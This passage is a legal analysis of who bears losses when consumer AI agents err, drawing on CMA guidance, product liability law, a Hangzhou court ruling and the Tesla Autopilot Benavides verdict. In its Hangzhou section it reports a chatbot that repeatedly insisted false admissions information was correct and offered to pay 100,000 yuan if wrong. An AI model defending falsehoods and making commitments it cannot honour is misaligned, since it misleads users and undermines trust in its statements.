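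The CMA expects businesses to test agents before using them, monitor their results and fix problems quickly. It wants "a human in the loop" who actively checks the agent's decisions, and that person should work for the business. OpenAI makes its users responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task". The two positions are compatible where the provider and its users check different things, but a provider in the UK would be unwise to rely on its customers alone to check its agent's work.

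Most of the CMA's examples involve businesses that use agents to deal with their own customers, as Air Canada did. One example closer to case B is a service whose agent asks consumers what they want, then finds the cheapest matching deals. The results must be accurate and fit the customer's criteria, and the business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched and any links with suppliers. In the case of the laptop that was $60 cheaper elsewhere, those disclosures would at least let the user know which shops the agent had left out.

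In a companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA imagines an agent that switches a consumer's energy supplier, cancels subscriptions and makes purchases. It lists liability for acting outside the customer's instructions among the possible safeguards. It also warns that people who delegate for long periods may get worse at spotting errors, which is a good reason not to rely on consumers as the main check.

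The paper creates no new rights, and the guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out. But it shows how the regulator is likely to use its powers.

### A contrary ruling from Hangzhou

A Chinese court was more lenient toward providers. The fullest account in English is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

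In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and repeated that the information was correct when he objected. City News Service quotes the app's reply in translation: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,400). The app also suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and stopped defending the false information only when he showed it official admissions documents. He followed this suggestion and sued the company behind the app for 9,999 yuan.

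The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It held that software cannot make a legally binding promise of its own, and that the company had not used the app to express an intention to pay. It also found that the man could not reasonably have taken the offer as the company's commitment, because such output is so unpredictable. The court treated the app as a service rather than a product, so the company was liable only if it had been at fault.

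The court found no fault. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen, and had used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. CTILS reports that the judges thought current technology could not check every answer on every subject. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation.

The ruling conflicts with *Moffatt* less than it seems. Rivers did not treat the chatbot's offer as a contract either. He ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt for money lost by relying on careless information about the airline's own fares. The man in Hangzhou, by contrast, asked about a university the provider did not run, found the mistake himself and proved no loss.

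The two decisions differ on warnings and reliance. The Hangzhou court's reasoning would help a provider that had warned the user in case B, although perhaps not enough. The court also expected providers to give special warnings at the right moment when professional questions put people or their property at risk. A notice on a welcome page might not meet that duty when an agent is about to finish someone's tax return.

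### The providers' case for disclaimers

Anthropic states in its terms that it would not offer the service without these limits on liability. Case B makes this more plausible. At the error rate assumed earlier, the average loss is $300 per return, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. A provider that paid for every mistake would, on average, lose money on such customers even before the cost of running the model.

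Users of a general-purpose agent also have very different amounts at stake. If the provider raised everyone's price to cover missed tax credits, people who only wanted help with recipes would pay for insurance they did not need. A provider that warns users that its agent makes mistakes is telling the truth, and is being more honest than DoNotPay was.

These arguments justify some limit on damages better than they justify the duty to check. The provider can also reduce the loss, since the automatic check in the earlier example would cut the average to $51 per return, or $4.25 a month. The provider could charge that amount only to people who used the tax feature, or it could decline to prepare returns. It can't reasonably advertise finished tax returns and then rely on a clause that requires laypeople to find the errors themselves.

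### Applying the law to case B

Suppose the user pays $20 a month for the agent and the provider has made no specific claims about tax. In the United States, the user has a weak case. The "as is" clause probably defeats a claim based on the quality of the return, so the user would have to prove carelessness. Even then, a court might award no more than $240 under OpenAI's cap or $120 under Anthropic's.

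The user has a considerably stronger case if the provider advertised that the agent "finds every credit you qualify for". The user can then claim the full $6,000 under state consumer protection law, and the cap should not apply where the state's law voids waivers. The user would have to show that they saw the advertisement, relied on it, and would have received the credit had they used an accountant or more suitable software. The provider could fairly answer that the user never uploaded the document proving they qualified.

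A British user with an equivalent loss could sue without pointing to a specific advertisement. The provider could not exclude its duty of care, and a cap of about £100 would probably fail the fairness test if carelessness had cost the user thousands. The user would still have to prove the carelessness, unless the court applied the rules on digital content. In the EU, the provider would have to show that the service met the required standard, although it might argue that occasional errors are normal for such agents. If the provider could not show this, the user could get back part of the subscription fee but would have to rely on national law to recover the rest of the loss.

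In all three places, the clause about checking should carry little weight in case B, because the user could not have followed it at a reasonable cost, and the provider knew that when it offered the agent to people who do not understand tax. The user should save the advertisement, the terms they accepted and the message in which the agent presented the return as finished, because the provider may change the first two before the user discovers the missing credit.

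## Proving that the agent was defective or carelessly built

If the user in case B never saw a specific advertisement, they need a claim that does not depend on the provider's promises. They could sue for negligence, or bring a product liability claim arguing that the agent was defective.

### Where a negligence claim fails

The user has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss, and each is harder when the error was one the user could not see.

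*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that American courts typically recognize a developer's duty to make software reliable and a duty to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. But a company's duty not to injure its users does not automatically include a duty to protect their money. In case B, the claim will often fail at this point because of the economic loss rule, described below.

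To prove a breach, the user has to show that the provider was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. One wrong tax return does not show this, because well-built agents also make mistakes. The user would need to know how often the agent misses credits, how the provider tested it and whether other customers had complained. They would have to get this information from the provider, because all they have is one return that looked normal.

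To prove causation, the user must show that the carelessness probably caused this particular error. Suppose the agent misses the credit in 5% of returns and a carefully built one would miss it in 0.85%, as in the earlier example of an automatic check. Carelessness then accounts for 83% of the errors, so it more likely than not caused this one. But if a careful agent would still have missed the credit in 3% of returns, carelessness accounts for only 40% of the errors, and every user's claim fails, including the claims of users whose losses it caused.

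Courts have faced this problem in medical cases where a patient might have died even with good treatment. Some courts award compensation for the lost chance of recovery. In case B, that would be 40% of $6,000, or $2,400. Herbosch would like courts to use such rules more widely, but notes that they mainly confine them to medical malpractice.

The loss itself is easier to prove if the user kept the documents showing that they qualified for the credit. The bigger risk is missing the deadline to sue. In California, for example, many negligence claims over lost money must be filed within two years. Courts often start that period only when the user discovered the error or should have discovered it, but the provider can still argue that the user should have noticed sooner.

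### How good the agent has to be

Herbosch argues that negligence law only requires the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, in reply to some scholars who think the law does not suit AI because nobody can predict what a model will do. For example, the provider of a tax agent knows that the agent will miss some credits, even if nobody can say on which returns.

Judges sometimes use the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, to decide how much care is reasonable. Under this formula, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent. The same comparison applies to the provider's precautions as to the user's own check.

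The automatic check in the earlier example saved an average of $249 per return, so a provider is careless to leave it out if the check costs only $2 per return. Catching 90% of missed credits instead of 83% would save another $21 per return, but a reasonable provider can stop at 83% if the improvement costs $30 per return. A user who then loses $6,000 to one of the remaining errors has no negligence claim, because negligence law leaves victims to bear losses that reasonable care would not have prevented.

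It is less clear what a court should compare the agent with. Suppose this agent misses the credit in 5% of returns, while human tax preparers miss it in 8% and most rival agents in 1%. Whether the agent looks defective then depends on whether the court compares it with humans or with its rivals. Herbosch treats neither comparison as decisive. Human error rates are often unknown, and beating humans may stop being enough as AI improves. An agent that does worse than its rivals may still be worth offering if it is cheaper or easier to get.

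A consumer can probably make a stronger case by comparing the agent with rival agents than with human accountants. An expert can run several agents on the same hundred tax returns, while nobody may have measured how often local accountants miss the tax credit at issue. A rival's lower error rate also suggests that the improvement was possible at a price consumers would pay. The comparison with accountants is still useful for a claim about warnings, because a provider that knew its agent did worse than the accountants it was replacing should have told users.

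The type of error also matters. An agent that claimed every credit on the list would never miss one, but it would expose users to penalties for credits they did not qualify for. Herbosch makes a similar point about medical scans, where missing a tumor is usually worse than a false alarm. A provider that quotes only a single accuracy figure, such as 95%, has therefore not shown that it struck a reasonable balance between the two types of error.

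Herbosch also considers an agent more reasonable if it explains its work, and suggests that explanations may be the only practical way for a layperson to supervise it. That is optimistic for case B, because the list of assumptions did little to improve users' accuracy in the Microsoft experiment.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, people generally cannot recover pure economic loss through negligence or product liability claims. If a defective boiler floods a kitchen, the owner can claim for the damage to the kitchen, but an owner who spends $6,000 on hotels because the boiler stopped working has to rely on the contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves.

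Courts usually give two reasons for the rule. The first is that the parties to a contract can agree in advance who bears a financial risk and set the price accordingly. This depends on the customer being able to judge the risk, but as Herbosch points out, a developer cannot fully inform users about a system whose behavior it cannot fully predict. The second reason is that financial losses can spread without limit, as when a blocked road costs hundreds of shops a day's sales. This hardly applies to case B, where one customer lost a refund.

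Courts apply the economic loss rule, which can bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, to consumers. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner argued that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to modify his loans before he lost his home. The California Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim because it arose from the mortgage contract. An AI provider can similarly argue that a consumer's negligence claim arises from its terms of service.

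There are several exceptions, but most fit case B badly:

- **Professional services.** Clients can sue lawyers and accountants for careless work that costs them money. The user would have to persuade a court that the provider acted as a tax professional and did not just sell software. Herbosch notes that courts have been reluctant to hold programmers to a professional standard.
- **Careless false statements.** Moffatt won against Air Canada in Canada on this basis. Many American courts do not allow such a claim over statements made while carrying out a contract between the same parties.
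- **A special relationship.** California courts sometimes allow a claim for lost money when the defendant could foresee harm to a particular person. After *Sheen*, this is more promising against a separate developer than against a provider that has a contract with the user.
- **Fraud.** A provider that lies about its test results cannot rely on the rule, but the user has to prove that it lied.

In English law, the main exception applies when the defendant has assumed responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, as a bank may when it gives a credit reference. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and Consumer Rights in India* that India's consumer statute also excludes economic loss from product liability. They think a chatbot's false information about refunds could instead count as a deficient service there, provided the consumer paid for the service.

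The rule decides most claims about consumer agents because these agents mainly handle purchases, payments and paperwork. In all three examples, a user with excellent evidence of carelessness could lose before a court considered the evidence.

### Is AI software a product?

The economic loss rule also applies to product liability, so calling the agent a product does not help in case B. The classification matters when someone is hurt.

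The leading American decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on its app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

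Earlier cases had made a similar distinction. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the contents of a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it failed to do what it was designed to do. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a program used to assess defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. One reason was that nobody had distributed the program commercially, whereas companies do distribute consumer agents commercially.

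In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health with addictive platforms. Kumar and colleagues see the case as a useful model for claims about defective design. It is less useful for deciding whether AI agents count as products, because the judge overseeing the California cases rejected the product liability claims in 2023 but let negligence claims continue.

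Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products, but acknowledges that an agent looks more like a service when its maker runs it and sells the results. Most consumer agents are sold this way. The user in the injury cases should therefore plead both product liability and negligence.

Even then, liability may not be strict. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful the maker was. Many courts find a design defect only if the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, such as an agent with an automatic check, so the cost comparison applies again. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

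Herbosch proposes treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect. A developer that meant to train an agent on current drug warnings but used an outdated list would then be liable without proof of carelessness. The proposal is sensible for mistakes like that one, but no established case law supports it, and many errors can't be traced to a particular piece of bad data.

### What California's AB 316 changes

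AB 316 bars the defense that an AI acted autonomously, so the provider in case B could not avoid liability by arguing that the model skipped the credit on its own.

AB 316 removes only one defense. The provider can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, that its carelessness did not cause the error, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law also does not create a duty of care or an exception to the economic loss rule, and the user still has to prove the claim.

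### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles the classification question in the EU by listing software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.

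Older products stay under the previous rules. But an update can count as a new product if it changes what the software does in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. A provider that launched a shopping agent in November 2026 and later gave it control of medical orders might come under the new rules.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers AI systems that run in the cloud, according to its recitals, which explain how to read the articles. It also covers free software that a company supplies commercially, but it does not treat information as a product. A provider might therefore argue that its agent merely gave bad information. That argument is weaker when the agent itself acted on the information, for example by buying the wrong medicine.

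A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company trained the model. The model's developer can also be liable if the model was a defective component. However, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the brand owner is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

The directive covers only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
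- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Consumers can also claim financial losses caused by such damage. Someone whose agent deletes their family photos can claim the cost of restoring them, but the $6,000 loss in case B did not result from any damage on the list.

Case B also fails on the definition of a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the recitals distinguish safety from fitness for use. An agent that misses tax credits performs poorly but is not unsafe in this sense.

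### Easier proof under the directive

For the losses it does cover, the directive makes it easier in several ways to prove an error that the claimant could not see. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

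Courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. The European Union's recitals use the example of a glass bottle that explodes during normal use. An agent that ordered 100 times the requested dose of a medicine might qualify, but most errors that consumers cannot see would not. Once a defect is established, courts presume that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

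The most useful rule for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after the company has disclosed evidence. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and the company cannot cap its liability by contract. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries can limit this defense. These rules do not make ordinary negligence claims easier to prove. A separate AI Liability Directive would have done so, but the EU withdrew it, and in October 2026 lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

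### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Hungary's parliament acted first, in December 2025. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on track to adopt theirs in the fall. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

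Several countries were going to miss the deadline. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new product liability law on November 19, but the law was due to take effect only on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

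The delay affects claimants because the directive does not apply directly between a consumer and a company. If a country has no new law, its courts must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old wording allows. A consumer who still loses may have a claim against the state for missing the deadline, but would have to bring a second lawsuit.

The national laws will also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, note that Germany's draft lets companies rely on the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, while Finland's does not. Denmark's draft would let courts order companies to compile new documents from existing information. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for when proof is too difficult, and questions whether the directive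 allows this.

### The records a claimant needs

Whichever law applies, the user has to reconstruct what happened. The most important records are usually in the provider's hands.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and uploaded documents | The user asked for the right thing and supplied the facts | User and provider |
| Action log | What the agent read and did, and which checks it ran | Provider |
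| Model version and settings | Which system an expert should test | Provider and developer |
| Warnings and approval screens | What the user knew before the agent acted | Provider, and the user if they took screenshots |
| Test results and earlier complaints | The error rate and what the company knew about it | Provider and developer |

It is easy to overlook which version of the model made the error. If the provider has since replaced that version, testing the new one may provide little evidence about the old one. Even the same model can give different answers to the same request, so an expert would need to run it many times, which can easily cost more than the $6,000 at stake. In California's small claims courts, the user also has almost no formal way to demand documents from the provider before the hearing.

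Under the EU directive, courts presume a defect if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which would not normally include a consumer tax or shopping agent. If no law required the log, its absence does not trigger the presumption, but it may help the consumer argue that proof is excessively difficult.

American companies must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company then loses electronic records through carelessness, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can also tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone complained usually has neither consequence. Such deletion is a serious problem in case B, where the user finds the error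 years later.

Herbosch suggests treating good logging as part of reasonable care. This would suit tasks the user cannot check, because the user cannot recreate a log that the provider can store cheaply. Until courts accept this, the user should save the conversation and write to the provider as soon as they find the error, asking it to preserve the log and identify the model version. British and EU users can also request their personal data, which should include much of their history with the agent. The provider normally has a month to respond.

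### Case B under the three systems

In the United States, the user's negligence claim will probably fail under the economic loss rule, even if the provider skipped a check that would have cost $2. A product liability claim fails for the same reason. The best remaining argument is that the provider acted as a tax professional, but the provider probably disclaims that role in its terms of service. If an advertisement was misleading, the user has a better claim under consumer protection law.

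In the EU, the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Germany's general negligence rule does not cover it either, while France's does. But a French user who has a contract with the provider normally has to sue under that contract, so French negligence law is more useful against a separate developer. In most cases, the user has a better chance with a contract claim than with a negligence claim.

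In the UK, the user can already sue the provider in contract for failing to use reasonable care, and negligence adds little to that claim. A separate developer would probably not be liable, because it has not assumed responsibility for the user's tax affairs. Strict liability does not help either, because it is largely confined to physical goods, as Coyle notes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*.

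### If the same mistake causes an injury

Suppose the user uploads a list of prescriptions and asks the agent to order a painkiller that is safe to take with them. The agent misses a blood thinner on the list, much as it missed the tax credit, and orders ibuprofen. The combination causes internal bleeding, which costs the user $6,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

The amount is the same as in case B, but the economic loss rule no longer applies because the loss follows from an injury. In the United States, the user can sue for negligence and argue that a simple automatic check would have caught the drug interaction. The user can also rely on *Garcia* to claim that the agent's design was defective. The provider would reply that the claim is about bad information, as in the mushroom case, and the user would answer that the agent chose and ordered the drug. If the court accepts that the agent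 is a product, the provider's $100 cap generally will not limit its liability for the product liability claim.

In an EU country that has adopted the directive, the user has a much stronger case. The provider is liable without proof of carelessness if the agent was defective, and the user can ask for the log. If the evidence is too complex, the user needs to show only that a defect probably existed and probably caused the bleeding. The user can recover the bills and lost wages, and many countries would add compensation for pain.

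A user in Great Britain would probably have to prove negligence, because it is doubtful that strict liability covers an agent that runs in the cloud. The provider cannot exclude liability for injuries caused by its negligence. Northern Ireland is different because it also has to implement the EU directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. In all these places, the provider could point to the warning about blood thinners on the ibuprofen packet and argue that the user was partly at fault.

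## Dividing the loss when the user failed to supervise: driver-assistance cases

If a user was partly at fault, a court usually reduces the compensation rather than rejecting the whole claim. Under comparative fault, a jury first determines the total loss, then divides responsibility for it by percentage among the people and companies whose fault contributed. If a user lost $10,000 and was 30% at fault, a provider responsible for the other 70% pays $7,000.

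American states differ on how much a claimant who was largely at fault can recover. In California, a claimant who was 90% at fault can still recover 10% of the loss. In most states, a claimant who was more than half at fault recovers nothing, and Florida adopted that rule in 2023. A few states, including Virginia, keep the older rule that any fault by the claimant defeats a negligence claim. British judges reduce the damages by whatever share they consider fair, with no fixed cutoff.

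The closest precedents for a user's failure to supervise software are cases about cars that steer and brake by themselves but need a driver to watch the road.

### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from work in Boca Raton, Florida, to Key Largo, about 100 miles away. He was using Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025), he was on the phone with an airline to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it.

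The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

McGee's own conduct was bad. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida records that Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, and that he pressed the accelerator to go faster. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at 62 mph gave him 11 seconds to look up.

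McGee had also stopped paying attention before. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot switched itself off, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on his final trip. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued using Autopilot.

### The evidence against Tesla

The strikeouts also counted against Tesla, because its system had recorded the misuse and still let McGee continue after a few seconds in Park. One of the claimants' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

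The claimants argued that the car should have had three more safeguards. The first was geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them use it on a two-lane county road like the one McGee was on. The second was a camera to check whether the driver was watching. Tesla relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel, and some owners defeated this by wedging an orange or a water bottle into it. The third was automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. McGee's car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

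Tesla's marketing mattered because it could explain why a driver would stop watching. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety". There was no evidence that McGee had seen either statement, but he had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving hands-free. He testified that he knew he was responsible for the driving and that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

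Many users of AI agents probably also believe that they are responsible under the terms they accepted, yet expect the agent to get the job right.

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee was the only real cause of the crash. She refused. Under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes, and a company's design can be one of them even if the driver's conduct was the main one. The claimants' experts had conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car too, but Bloom left it to the jury to decide whether he would have.

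### From percentages to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. Tesla's share was therefore:

- 33% × $59 million = $19.5 million for the parents
- 33% × $70 million = $23.1 million for Angulo

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and do not depend on the size of the claimant's loss. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

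McGee's 67% share came to $86.4 million, but the claimants could not collect it from Tesla. He had already settled with them for an undisclosed sum. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share. In some other states, a claimant can collect the whole sum from one defendant, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. This difference could matter to a user who sues both a provider and a developer if one of them cannot pay.

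Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

### The appeal

In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped with the driver pressing the accelerator. It warned that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, because any such feature may embolden a few reckless drivers. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026 and held that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

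Tesla's point about the accelerator is a good answer to the claim about automatic braking. It is a weaker answer to the claims about geofencing and driver monitoring, because those safeguards would have acted well before the last few seconds.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the appeal in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). Several business groups also supported it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that ordinary consumers in 2019 did not expect the safeguards that the car lacked, and that a car that braked for objects outside its lane could have reacted to phantom threats and caused collisions. WLF (2026), a legal foundation,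 objects to punishing Tesla when the driver bore most of the fault. That objection is weak on its own, because punitive damages concern how badly Tesla behaved. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla followed industry standards, is stronger.

The appeal was still pending in August 2026. The amount at stake depends partly on Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. Tesla counts only its own 33% share of the compensation toward the cap. If the court counted the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award.

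| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages fall to the amount of Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| The court removes the punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
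| The court finds that McGee was the only cause | $0 | $0 | $0 |

One verdict is weak evidence of what other juries will do. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. The company has settled other cases since *Benavides*, including one over a fatal 2023 crash involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports a September settlement in another case.

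### When the human takes the blame

In criminal cases, the person at the wheel has fared worse than the company. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Sensor data suggested that Riad had a hand on the wheel, but nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

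In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and police found that her phone was streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

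Federal crash investigators also blamed Uber. The car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor.

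The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person had limited control over the automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Vasquez's case fits this description well. Uber designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while the car did nearly everything, and only that person got a criminal record. Riad's case fits less well, because he was an ordinary driver on a public road and had accepted a driver's duties. *Benavides* hardly fits. The jury assigned most of the blame to McGee, who deserved much of it, but still ordered Tesla to pay damages.

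The type of case explains some of this difference. A civil jury can divide blame between a driver and a company, while a criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty. It is also much easier to prove that a driver looked away than that a company committed a crime. Elish's idea is therefore a useful warning against looking only at the last human who touched the system, but it does not establish how large that person's share of the blame should be.

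If an agent's terms of service make the user responsible for everything the agent does, the effect can be similar to prosecuting a driver for failing to supervise a driver-assistance system, even though nobody prosecutes a shopper for approving the wrong ticket. The user is arguably worse off than the driver, because the user bears the loss as well as the blame.

### Paying first and dividing later

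Britain takes a different approach to cars that really drive themselves. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driving seat. The victim does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

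The insurer can still reduce the payment for the victim's own carelessness, and it owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car drive itself.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with criminal blame. While an authorized system is driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light. A company that vouches for the system must answer to the regulator for how it drives. The person must still take over when the car signals them to, and stays responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

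Neither Act would have protected McGee, because Autopilot needs constant supervision. But the 2024 Act also makes it an offense to market a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. This offense directly addresses McGee's two beliefs.

Germany keeps more of the responsibility on people. The registered keeper of a car is strictly liable for injuries and property damage it causes, and the keeper's insurer pays the victims. The driver is also liable unless they prove that they were not at fault. Since 2017, the person at the wheel of a highly automated car, who is still legally the driver, may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. They must do so when the system signals or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the situation. For crashes that such systems cause, the law doubles the usual limits on the keeper's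 strict liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage.

Since 2021, Germany has also allowed cars with no driver on approved routes, as long as a human technical supervisor can intervene remotely.

The countries differ most on how the person in the driving seat can claim for their own injuries. In Britain, they can claim from the insurer. In Germany, they generally cannot use the keeper's strict liability and may have to sue the manufacturer. The user of an AI agent is both the supervisor and the victim, so a German-style scheme would exclude the person who most needs it.

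In both countries, victims can get money without a long argument about fault first. But the strict rules cover only injury and property damage, so even a direct copy would not cover a wrong ticket or a lost tax refund.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

An approval screen puts the user in roughly McGee's position, because the software does the work and the human has to catch its mistakes. People are bad at this in both settings, as the testers who approved dangerous commands showed. But *Benavides* differs from a typical agent claim in ways that mostly weaken the case for blaming the user, though they also weaken the claim for compensation.

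McGee could have seen the danger by looking up, and the user in case A could have seen the mistake at a glance. The user in case B could have studied the return for an hour without noticing the mistake. A court that treats both users as inattentive drivers overlooks this difference.

Traffic law requires drivers to watch the road to protect other people, and they cannot contract out of that duty. A user's duty to check an agent's work, by contrast, comes mainly from terms the provider wrote to protect itself. McGee put strangers' lives at risk, while an inattentive shopper usually risks only their own money. A judge therefore has good reason to enforce the driver's duty strictly and to ask whether the user's duty was reasonable at all.

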